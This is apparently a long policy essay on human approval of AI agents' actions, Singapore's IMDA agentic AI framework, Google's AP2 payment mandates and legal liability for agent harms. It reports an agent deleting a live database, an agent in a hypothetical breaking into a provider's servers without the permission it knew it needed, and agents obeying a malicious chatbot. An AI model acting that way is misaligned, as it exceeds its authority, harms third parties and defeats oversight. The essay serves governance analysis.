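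Asking for approval less often does nothing about automation bias, and a more reliable agent may make it worse. A firm can counter the bias by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, among the real requests. If it adds one fake invoice a day, the supervisor regularly has something to find, and the firm learns how many she catches. If she starts catching fewer, the firm could give her a break or different duties. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a firm could misuse the results to judge employees' performance. Still, a firm that has never tested its approvers has little basis for claiming that their approval protects anyone.

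Reviewing a plan takes less time than reviewing every step. A programmer can read a ten-line plan, correct a misunderstanding and let the agent work. But if nothing obliges the agent to follow the plan, it can still do things the programmer never approved. PocketOS's agent deleted a database, which no reasonable plan for its task would have mentioned. Plan review is much stronger when software turns the approved plan into limits, as Sapien does when it writes a policy for each task, and stops the agent if it goes beyond them.

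Some harms would escape both plan review and step-by-step approval. In another example from Baum and colleagues, the research leader's agent declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. She could have approved each refusal without noticing the pattern, but she would see it if she reviewed the whole week, and could then change the agent's instructions. That is soon enough in this case because she can rearrange the missed meetings.

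Interruption suits long tasks whose early steps are easy to undo. A programmer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it and restore the old version. Interruption offers little protection against fast, irreversible actions. PocketOS's database disappeared in nine seconds, and Vasquez had one second to react after she looked up. Interruption also requires the person to keep following the work, which automation makes harder. Agents can help by stopping to ask questions, and Anthropic found that Claude Code did so more often on complex tasks. But an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask, and PocketOS's agent guessed instead of asking.

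The remaining option is to have another AI system review the requests, as Claude Code's Auto Mode already does. Such a system does not get bored after hundreds of requests. In Sistla and colleagues' tests, the reviewing model did far better than the supervisor does at 100 requests a day. But a reviewing model can share the blind spots of the model it reviews, particularly if the same company trained both. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions, which is tedious but which software can do every time.

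If the furniture maker replaced its supervisor with an AI reviewer, it might catch more forged invoices, but it would no longer have an employee to blame for those that got through. The finance director would then have to answer for choosing the reviewer, testing it on the firm's own payments and deciding which payments still needed a person to review them.

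## Singapore's governance framework: fixed limits first, human approval for what remains

The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) offers advice to firms deciding which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies had commented. The advice is close to the common view that software should limit what an agent can do and people should deal with the rest. Under the framework, the organisation deploying the agent must remain accountable for what it does.

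The framework is voluntary. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) presents it as guidance in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework contains no penalties and no rule about who must pay for harm. IMDA discusses civil liability in a separate paper.

Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked whether the government will go further than its voluntary code. In May, one asked what would turn the code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that organisations should not allow "high stakes or irreversible actions to take place without human review", but did not say what would lead it to make this compulsory. In July, MDDI (2026) was asked whether it would mandate human oversight of fully automated decisions. It answered that existing laws already addressed many AI risks, and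 made no commitment. When another member asked in August what standard of care applied to deployers, MDDI (2026) referred him to the framework, which doesn't set one.

### Limits before prompts

IMDA first asks how bad a mistake in the task would be and how likely it is. The impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo the changes. Mistakes become more likely as the agent has more freedom, does more complex tasks and handles more content from unknown sources. Using another company's agent adds to the risk because the deployer can't see as much of how it works.

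By these criteria, the furniture maker's invoice agent is risky, because money is hard to recover and anyone can send the firm an invoice. An agent that only summarises internal meetings would be much less risky on both counts. The framework has no formula for combining the factors, and it leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That makes sense for losses the organisation will bear itself, but less so for losses that fall on others, such as the car rental firms that depended on PocketOS.

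The next step is to set limits. IMDA prefers deterministic limits to prompts, because the model may fail to follow a prompt. Access controls should make a forbidden tool unavailable, and if the agent must follow a fixed procedure, the software should impose the order of the steps. IMDA adds that a limit in the system applies to all users, even though they write different prompts.

IMDA allows some limits to be enforced without fixed rules. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms for a fixed rule, so a model may be better at detecting it. Where a limit is less reliable, the deployer should add monitoring or human review.

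Setting fixed limits first lets people concentrate on the decisions that fixed rules handle worst. If software blocks every payment to an unlisted account, the supervisor can spend her time checking whether invoices are genuine. The drug company MSD describes a similar order in its contribution to the framework. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency and is building software that enforces policies while agents run. It wants this software in place before it enables the higher levels.

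### Actions that need approval

IMDA suggests four triggers for an approval checkpoint:

- **High stakes:** the agent is about to edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as healthcare, or do something that may create liability.
- **Irreversibility:** it is about to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
- **Unusual behaviour:** it tries to enter a database outside its job, for example, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
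- **The user's own limits:** a user may want to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

Taken literally, the second trigger covers nearly everything the invoice agent does, so the supervisor would again receive 200 requests a day. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. But with a £5,000 threshold, the forged £4,200 invoice would again be paid without approval. The trigger for unusual behaviour could catch it if the firm has defined a recent change of bank details as unusual.

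A firm can also reduce approval requests by limiting the damage an agent can do. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, lets its programmers run coding agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Inside it, the agent can run some commands without asking each time.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. For a complicated task, the reviewer might edit the agent's plan instead of accepting or rejecting it. For a high-risk action, the firm can require a written reason. IMDA also wants reviewers to know the subject, and notes that people who use an agent to write software may be unable to judge the code.

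If the approver is unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the framework recommends refusing the action. Refusal is a sensible default for a payment, which can usually go out the next day. It is a worse default where delay can cause harm, as when Uber's self-driving car held back hard braking for a second while it was still heading towards Elaine Herzberg.

### Dayos and Tencent

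The fullest example in the IMDA framework comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before the launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

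| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Propose a solution, adjust it and close the ticket | The user confirms the solution; a designated reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, corrections to how they exchange data | Investigate and propose a fix | A qualified engineer, before anything changes |
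| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to the live system, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | People do the work themselves |

On a day with 200 tickets, engineers would have 60 proposed fixes to approve and 20 tickets to handle themselves. At five minutes each, the approvals would still take five hours. The tiers make the work manageable for a team, though probably not for one engineer with other duties.

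Tier 1 is less safe than it looks because the user who confirms the solution is the one who asked for it. The confirmation shows only that the user is satisfied, which doesn't establish that they were entitled to the access. An impostor who asks for a password reset will confirm it. The company can reverse the reset later, but it can't undo the disclosure of any files the impostor read before the audit.

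This arrangement also depends on sorting requests into the right tier. Granting an access request (Tier 1) looks a lot like changing permissions (Tier 3). The agent itself judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so a mistake could let it act on a request that should have gone to a person. A fixed limit would help, such as giving the agent no credentials that can change sensitive permissions. Dayos does not say whether software blocks the agent from taking Tier 3 actions or whether the agent is merely instructed to avoid them.

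Tencent, the Chinese technology company, bases the default permissions for its coding agent, CodeBuddy, mainly on the type of tool, whereas Dayos looks at the consequences of a task. The agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run a command or fetch something from the internet. Users and organisations can relax these defaults for a low-risk project, such as a prototype with no access to live systems.

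This suits a general coding agent, whose tasks nobody can list in advance. But knowing which tool an agent uses gives only a rough idea of the danger, since one command may list the files in a folder and another may delete a database. CodeBuddy's approvals for editing files expire at the end of a session, while approvals for running commands, which is often more dangerous, can be permanent for a project or a particular command.

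Tencent's CodeBuddy addresses this in two ways. It explains complicated commands in plain language, and it monitors for suspicious ones, which need fresh approval even if the user has already allowed similar commands. Both could have helped at PocketOS, where a plain explanation that the command would delete a live database might have stopped anyone who read it. But these measures work only if the explanation is right and the monitor recognises the danger, so they are weaker than a token that cannot delete anything.

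### Who does what

IMDA divides the work inside an organisation between four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set the baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the usage policies, attend training and report problems.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC, for example, divides responsibility for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate purpose, and is accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The team that built the system maintains its guardrails and handles changes to the underlying model, and users check and approve the drafts.

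The most useful part of this arrangement is the owner, who is accountable if the reviewers have no time to check the drafts, as the finance director would be at the furniture maker. PwC's example does not cover what happens if the risk team advises against something and the builders go ahead anyway. It is also a fairly easy case, because a bad draft does no harm until somebody uses it.

Singapore's government is applying the same idea to its own agents. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), GovTech is developing an internal registry of the agents that public agencies deploy and the officers responsible for them. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in November, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." A registry makes the responsible officer easy to find, but that officer also needs the power to change or stop the agent.

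IMDA tells deployers that use outside suppliers to set each side's obligations by contract, and to restrict what the agent does if the supplier can't offer enough control. An international meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore in May 2026 led to a more detailed division of responsibility between companies, part of which covers least privilege and human oversight.

| Party | Least privilege | Human oversight |
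|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Limit permissions to the current task; check tool access before each use | Build the means for people to intervene; use the agent's record to decide when approval rules can be relaxed |
| Deployer | Fit the limits to its own operations; require new authorisation for anything outside them | Choose what people approve, monitor or review afterwards |
| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks | No separate duty |
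| Shared | Whoever controls the product enforces the isolation | Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps oversight consistent across them |

This is more helpful than IMDA's list for a firm that buys its agent, because it separates what the firm can do from what only its supplier can do. It still fits the PocketOS case badly. The cloud platform's duty in the table concerns where an agent runs, but Railway received the agent's command and carried it out, and the table lists no duty for a company in that role. It also lists none for the model developer, unless that company sells the agent too.

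Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable would free people for harder decisions, but the firm needs better evidence of reliability than past approvals. If a tired supervisor approves everything for six months, the agent will seem to have a perfect record, and the firm may remove her from the process even though it has learnt nothing about the agent. Dayos, which plans to reconsider some Tier 3 work as safeguards improve, would need to know how often its engineers' approvals turned out to be wrong.

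### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. Baker McKenzie's legal summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists two measures among the additions in version 1.5. The first is the override rate, which is how often people reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The second is how long people take to respond, since a short response time may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias.

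IMDA is right to write "may", because a low override rate can also mean that the agent is rarely wrong, as can the 93 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, the override rate equals the share of proposals that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong proposals that they catch. The invented cases below all produce the same override rate.

| Proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals the reviewer catches | Override rate | Wrong proposals approved per 1,000 |
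|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 20 |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 180 |

A firm that looked only at the override rate could not tell the perfect reviewer from the one who lets 180 mistakes through. A falling rate is equally ambiguous, since the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking.

The measure is even weaker when harmful requests are rare. If the furniture maker's supervisor sees 40 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful, 25 working days would bring 1,000 requests, of which two on average would be harmful. A perfect supervisor would then reject only about two more requests than one who approved everything without looking. In about one such period in seven, no harmful request would arrive, and the two supervisors' records would be identical.

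Response times are more informative here because every request produces one. If a proper check takes 90 seconds and the supervisor averages five seconds, she is almost certainly not checking. A long response is harder to interpret, because she may have worked carefully or left the request open while she was away. An experienced person may also need only a moment to approve a routine request such as the monthly electricity bill, so the firm should compare times for similar requests.

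IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This could expose someone who approves everything. But if most of the team approves out of habit, the careful reviewer will stand out instead, and a manager who treats the average as correct will discourage her. Reviewers who know the firm tracks their override rate might also reject a few harmless requests to look attentive.

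The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many proposals were wrong. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would provide that number for a small sample. To get it for real requests, a second reviewer could check some of the approved ones without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

### How good the evidence is

The company examples show that firms can put the framework into practice, but they are weak evidence that doing so prevents harm. IMDA invites organisations to submit their own experiences as examples of responsible deployment, so a company whose agent had caused harm, such as by deleting a customer's database, would be unlikely to submit its case.

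The figures companies chose to report are mostly about savings. Dayos retired its old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no figures for tickets the agent put in the wrong tier, fixes that engineers refused or findings from the biweekly audits, and it doesn't compare its results with the old system's. Dayos also sells the platform the agent runs on, so it has an interest in presenting the results favourably.

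Workday's contribution has a similar weakness. It describes agents that the company uses in its own recruitment, and says the company tells users in factsheets that these agents cannot make hiring decisions. Workday makes much the same claim about its customers' tools in the *Mobley* litigation, where the applicants dispute it. The factsheets are evidence of what Workday tells users, but a court would also want to know what recruiters did with the agents' recommendations.

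Two of the examples describe actual tests. In one, Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. An agent filling in social assistance applications included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. Some agents also visited arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told them to. In the other, the consultancy Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights to check whether a property company's agent would reveal information to the wrong people. These tests help find faults in an agent or its access controls, but they do not measure whether human reviewers catch its mistakes.

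Singapore has begun to ask for better evidence that agents' safeguards work. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that IMDA launched a starter kit in October for testing agents, which covers whether they respect their permissions and whether safeguards work as expected. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI. Accreditation would matter because deployers have less reason to trust a supplier's tests of its own product.

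The government may eventually require some of this. The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* reports that Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, wants organisations to limit what agents can access and do, as well as give them instructions. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports that she told Parliament safeguards for higher-risk uses could include independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work. For an approval checkpoint, that evidence would have to include how many bad requests the reviewers approved, and none of the companies in the framework has published that number there.

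## Agents that make payments: recording who authorised what

When an agent spends money, somebody may later have to prove who authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in 2025, is a set of technical rules for recording that authorisation. It turns a shopper's decision into signed limits, which other companies' software can check before a payment and produce as evidence afterwards.

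IBM's *AI gets a wallet* reports that Google was working with more than 60 companies, including American Express and PayPal, on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body known for passkeys, and published version 0.2. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, that version added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the FIDO group now developing AP2 has chairs from Mastercard and Visa.

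More companies back AP2 than use it. Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, listed it in July 2026 as in early pilots, with no verified production use by outside companies. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an IMF note, describes adoption of agentic payments in general as early. AP2 also has competitors. Clifford Chance (2026) counts four major standards that appeared within a year, and PYMNTS, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), doubts that any single one will win. AP2 is therefore useful here mainly as a detailed design, because there is little experience of how it works in real disputes.

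### Buying a pair of shoes

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* involves five parties, which its documentation illustrates with the purchase of a pair of gold sneakers for $199. The shopping agent finds the shoes and fills the basket. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, controls access to the user's card. The merchant sells the shoes, and its payment processor handles the payment. The fifth party is the "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user what she is agreeing to. No language model may run that screen, and every check has to run in deterministic code, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

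If the user is present, the purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent drafts two documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card.
3. The trusted surface shows her both mandates. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
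4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a token for the purchase.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the basket, and its processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket.
6. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's description of the basket. If anyone later changes the shoes or the price, the code no longer matches.

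A user who will be away when the agent makes a purchase can't approve the final basket, so she approves limits in advance. The agent drafts "open" mandates containing those limits, and she signs them on the trusted surface before she leaves. Once the agent has found the shoes, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for the actual purchase. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the key.

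AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* set these limits in the example:

| Limit | In the example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", identified by a product code | Merchant |
| Shop | Demo Merchant | Merchant |
| Payee | Demo Merchant | Credential provider and, if involved, card network |
| Amount | At most $200 | Credential provider and, if involved, card network |
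| Expiry | One hour after signing | Everyone who verifies the mandate |

A payment mandate can also set a total budget, the number of repeat payments, the permitted cards and a range of payment dates. If the merchant or the credential provider can't determine whether a purchase meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase herself. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider set of rules for online shopping, can incorporate AP2. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2, UCP requires the merchant to refuse any order that arrives without a checkout mandate.

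The design has two weak points. First, only the merchant checks the item before the sale, and the merchant has an interest in making the sale. The card network receives the amount, the payee and the hash, but doesn't need to receive the item details. Second, the specification forbids the agent to use one open mandate for several purchases unless the user allowed repeats, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker. A compromised agent could ignore the rule unless the credential provider kept track of the mandates it had already seen.

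### What the record proves

In a dispute, an investigator repeats the original checks, recomputes the hash and matches each receipt to its mandate. If everything agrees, the documents count under the specification as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The specification does not set rules for how long to keep the documents, how to retrieve them or how to decide the dispute. A card network, for instance, would hold the payment mandate but would have to get the checkout mandate from the merchant or the agent.

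AP2 lets either the user or, after the user has consented, a trusted agent provider sign an open mandate. The sample mandates carry a provider's key. When the provider signs, the record proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence if the user is in dispute with that provider.

AP2's promise of "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user" overstates what a mandate can prove, because the agent works out what the user wants and drafts the limits, and the user then approves the draft. In the version IBM described, an "intent mandate" recorded a request such as "Find me a pair of white shoes", but the mandates in version 0.2 have no field for the user's request. Verifiable Intent, a companion standard from Google and Mastercard, is meant to record what an agent was instructed to do, which could fill part of this gap.

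### The wrong shoes for $199

Suppose the user asks for a women's size 9, costing up to $200, as a present for her sister's birthday on Saturday. The agent could spend $199 and still make a mistake, for example by buying the wrong size or choosing a delivery date after Saturday.

| What goes wrong | Merchant's check | Payment check | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mandate allows only size 9, but the agent orders size 7 | Fails | Passes | A merchant that completes the sale has ignored the limit |
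| The agent puts size 7 in the mandate, and the user signs it | Passes | Passes | The user approved size 7 |
| The agent orders the right shoes for delivery on Monday | Passes | Passes | Nothing about the birthday |
| The agent orders the right shoes, but the merchant sends size 7 | Passes | Passes | A correct order, but not what arrived |

The second row is the most troubling. In AP2's sample open mandate, the item's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only inside a long product code. A user shown only the title could approve the wrong size with no way to notice.

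None of the defined limits covers the delivery date in the third row, though developers can add new kinds of limit. For the fourth row, evidence of delivery has to come from another source, and *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes a companion protocol to supply it.

A user who argues to her bank that she did not authorise an agent's payment will usually lose. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that American law presumes an electronic transfer from a consumer's account to be authorised if she gave the agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent then did something she never intended. Credit cards give her more protection, because she can dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the merchant then bears the loss, even if the agent made the mistake.

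A business such as the furniture maker has less protection. If its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the firm even if nobody authorised it.

Under British law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, writes that consumers usually give this consent when they authenticate the payment, whether or not an AI system chose the goods. This fits a user who approves a finished basket better than one who is absent when the agent pays, because the law assumes that somebody exercises judgement at the moment of authorisation. EU law has a similar test, and the law firm Ashurst treats the legal position as unsettled when an agent exceeds its mandate. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong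 payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that financial technology companies need a better answer to what counts as consent before payments by agents become widespread.

Coyle also identifies a gap in the British rules that reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into authorising a payment. If a fraudster tricks an agent instead, as with the forged invoice, the payment may still count as authorised, although no person was deceived when it was sent.

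Disputes between the user and the company that provides the agent are much less settled. Goodwin expects courts to decide them case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. It gives the example of an agent booking a flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that any ticket had to be usable, even though nobody had written that down.

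For the size 7 shoes, the provider should bear the loss if its agent misread the request and its screen hid the size. The user's case would be much weaker if the screen had clearly shown "size 7". For the late delivery, it matters whether she told the agent about the birthday, and only a record of their conversation can show that. The merchant's 30-day return policy, which also appears in AP2's example, would probably settle the dispute over the shoes, but no such policy covers a payment to a fraudster.

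### Valid signatures in the wrong combination

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that remains even when every payment carries a valid signature. Suppose the furniture maker has to pay one supplier £12,000 and three others £4,000 each. Before going on leave, the finance director approves a usual and an alternative account for each supplier, and a rule that at most one supplier may be paid through its alternative account. The firm later decides that the £12,000 should go to that supplier's alternative account. The payments fall due before the bank's software can verify that decision.

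An attacker who controls the agent can now mix the approvals. If the software caps the total sent to alternative accounts at £12,000, the attacker can send the large payment to the old account and all three small ones to alternative accounts, so all £24,000 goes to the wrong places. If the software instead allows only one payment to an alternative account, the attacker can misdirect the large payment and one small one, a total of £16,000.

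No rule can reduce that figure further without blocking something the director approved, because the software can't distinguish the attack from a day when the firm had decided to switch that small supplier. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations of larger batches, counting the switches instead of capping their value reduced the worst possible loss by 10 to 17 per cent, but by under 3 per cent across another 760 cases.

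Timely evidence of the firm's decision would remove the risk. An audit trail therefore has to show which approval was current when the money moved, and that someone had signed it.

### Acting on behalf of someone

The furniture maker could avoid all these mandates by letting its agent log in to the bank as the clerk. The bank's records would then show the clerk's name on every payment, and nobody could tell from them whether she or the agent had paid the forged invoice. The agent would have all of her access, much as PocketOS's agent could access an entire account. The firm also couldn't remove the agent's access without changing the clerk's login.

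A delegated credential identifies the agent separately from the person it acts for, and states what the agent may do and when its authority ends. The bank can then record, for example, that the agent paid £4,200 on a clerk's behalf, and the firm can cancel the agent's authority without affecting the clerk's.

*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal from the company ChainIT, works through a similar case. Jane, an employee, delegates invoice payments to her company's agent. Her delegation covers only approved vendors, sets limits of $5,000 and $25,000, and forbids the agent from passing on its authority. Above certain thresholds, a person has to confirm with a biometric check. For a routine $3,800 invoice, the system first reserves the money so that two simultaneous requests can't both spend it. It then issues a single-use credential for that payment. The agent never receives unrestricted access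 to the bank account, and the system records that Jane granted the authority.

Jane is answerable for the delegation, but someone else may have drawn up the vendor list or set the limits. If the record contained only her name, she could become the obvious person to blame for a mistake she could not have prevented.

### When the agents belong to different companies

Suppose the shopper asks a general assistant for the women's size 9. The assistant passes the job to a buying agent run by another company, but describes the shoe as "gold SuperShoe, size 9, under $200". The buying agent orders a men's size 9.

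Each company's log may be accurate. The assistant's log shows that it delegated the task, and the buying agent's log shows that it bought what the request described. The mistake happened in the handoff, when the word "women's" was lost from the request. An investigator could find it by comparing the shopper's words with the message the buying agent received. But if the assistant's log records only "task delegated", and the two companies number their tasks differently, the investigator may be unable to match the records.

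AP2 solves this problem between the merchant and the payment companies, because both mandates contain the same hash. The problem remains between the two agents, since version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. To solve it there, the companies would need a shared task number, and each would have to keep a signed copy of what it sent and received.

The experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 divided up the work of identifying agents and keeping audit trails, as well as the duties for least privilege and human oversight described earlier.

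| Party | Identity | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide verifiable information about the model and announce important changes to it | No separate duty |
| Agent developer | Build the system that issues credentials, so that agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what | Record inputs, tool use, results and reasoning; let users inspect what the agent did |
| Deployer | Set identity policies, manage credentials and renew checks when the agent or model changes | Protect the logs from tampering and monitor them for problems |
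| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere | No separate duty |
| Shared | Decide what happens to a credential when an agent outlives the session in which the user authorised it | Whoever runs the orchestration layer keeps the trail coherent across agents and companies |

The operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, is a sensible choice for the last duty because it arranges the handoffs and can give each one the same task number. But the shopper's assistant passed the job to an outside company, which may have used further agents of its own. Each company then coordinates only part of the chain, so they would have to agree by contract who keeps the complete trail. The other companies also have good reason to keep their own copies, because the operator may have caused the mistake.

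### Should traceability be compulsory?

The argument for making these records compulsory is that the people who need them usually don't control them. Shoppers have no access to the buying agent's logs, and IMDA's working group expected proof to be especially hard for consumers and others with little bargaining power. A company that expects its logs to show a mistake also has little reason to keep them voluntarily.

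Payment companies have started to impose such duties without waiting for legislation. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers of agentic payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep the records. Visa told Fintech News Singapore that a transaction that looks valid may still need to be questioned if the agent acted outside the consumer's intent. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that Singapore's central bank is asking banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent makes a payment.

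A complete trail raises a serious privacy objection because it would reveal what people buy and what they tell their assistants. AP2 limits this exposure by showing each company only the parts of a mandate it needs. For example, a merchant can confirm that it is on the user's list of acceptable shops without learning which rivals are on it. But no company then sees the whole transaction, so somebody must be able to put the parts together when a dispute arises.

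Storing and protecting these records also costs money, and merchants that have to support several competing standards will pay more. A full record is hard to justify for a $5 purchase. The law could require a basic record of every payment and the full conversation only for payments above a certain amount.

Orchestration software may create an agent for one small task and delete it minutes later, so giving each agent a permanent identity would be impractical. ChainIT's design gives the agent a temporary key for each session, which can be traced to a registered agent and to Jane. A temporary key is enough because an investigator only needs to find the company and the person behind the agent.

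Better records do not answer the objection that a signature proves approval but not understanding. Goodwin advises providers to record what the consumer reviewed and under what conditions, and warns that a checkbox is not enough. Even such a record can't show that she noticed the wrong size, particularly if she was signing her tenth mandate that day.

A compulsory record could therefore make the shopper's position worse. It would preserve her approval of size 7 but not her request for size 9, and the company whose agent made the mistake could use it against her. A fairer rule would require that company to keep the request too. If the company could not produce the request, the shopper's account would be presumed correct. IMDA's group listed evidential presumptions of this general kind for further study.

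## Singapore's test case: who pays when an agent breaks into a server to book a class

IMDA's working group on legal responsibility wrote its main hypothetical case about people harmed by an agent they had no dealings with. A shopper who gets the wrong shoes, by contrast, can at least complain to a company she dealt with.

In the case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y. The agent uses a browser as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Alice keeps her name, phone number and credit card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent a secure link to it. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

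One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document and breaks into Z's servers to get her details. The break-in causes Z more downtime and financial loss, and it exposes other customers' documents. Thieves use the leaked data to steal the identities of some of those customers, who also lose money. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the break-in as a high-impact action that needed Alice's permission, but noted that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

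Alice's safeguard was only a prompt instruction. The card had a payment limit, but that had no bearing on what went wrong.

The chain includes Alice, the agent developer Y, a model developer and a tooling provider, whose software carried out the clicks that the model chose. The working group considered treating Alice as a deployer, because she set the agent's goals and limits, but most members preferred to call her a user. The group had more than 20 members from law firms, universities, government and companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but none from a consumer organisation.

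### Duties to strangers

To win a negligence claim, Z and its customers must first show that someone owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any company in the chain could foreseeably harm them. But Singapore law also requires proximity, a sufficiently close and direct relationship. Y had never heard of Z's customers, and if it owed them a duty, it would seem to owe one to everyone.

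Some members answered that a company with more control over an agent is closer to the people the agent might harm. This argument is persuasive in Y's case, because Y chose to sell an agent that could reach almost any website, which put a large number of people at risk.

English law may lead to the same result. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, has published a non-binding statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Under the statement, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. The developer of a particular application is more exposed to liability, especially if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. Y would therefore be easier to hold liable than the model developer.

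In the United States, the claimants would face another obstacle, because negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving share tips. A listener who loses money on the tips has no claim against the trader. Under orthodox doctrine, people defrauded by an agent likewise have no claim against its developer.

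Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a narrower duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Breaking into a server fits that description. The proposal also eases the worry about a duty to the whole world, since it covers only a limited class of behaviour. Abungu (2026) instead proposes that courts relax the foreseeability requirement in claimants' favour, mainly when deciding whether a duty exists. That proposal covers personal injury, so it would not help people who lost only money.

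### What each party should have done

If a duty exists, the claimants must show that somebody fell short of reasonable care. The working group started from what each party controlled.

| Party | Measures that could count as reasonable care | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions; build in safeguards against illegal acts; disclose how reliably it asks for confirmation | Cannot foresee every product that others will build on the model |
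| Tooling provider | Block websites known to be harmful | Its software worked correctly, and the agent may not have used such a site |
| Y, agent developer | Test for disobedience and illegal acts; add safeguards if the results are poor; provide approval features; disclose remaining risks | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough |
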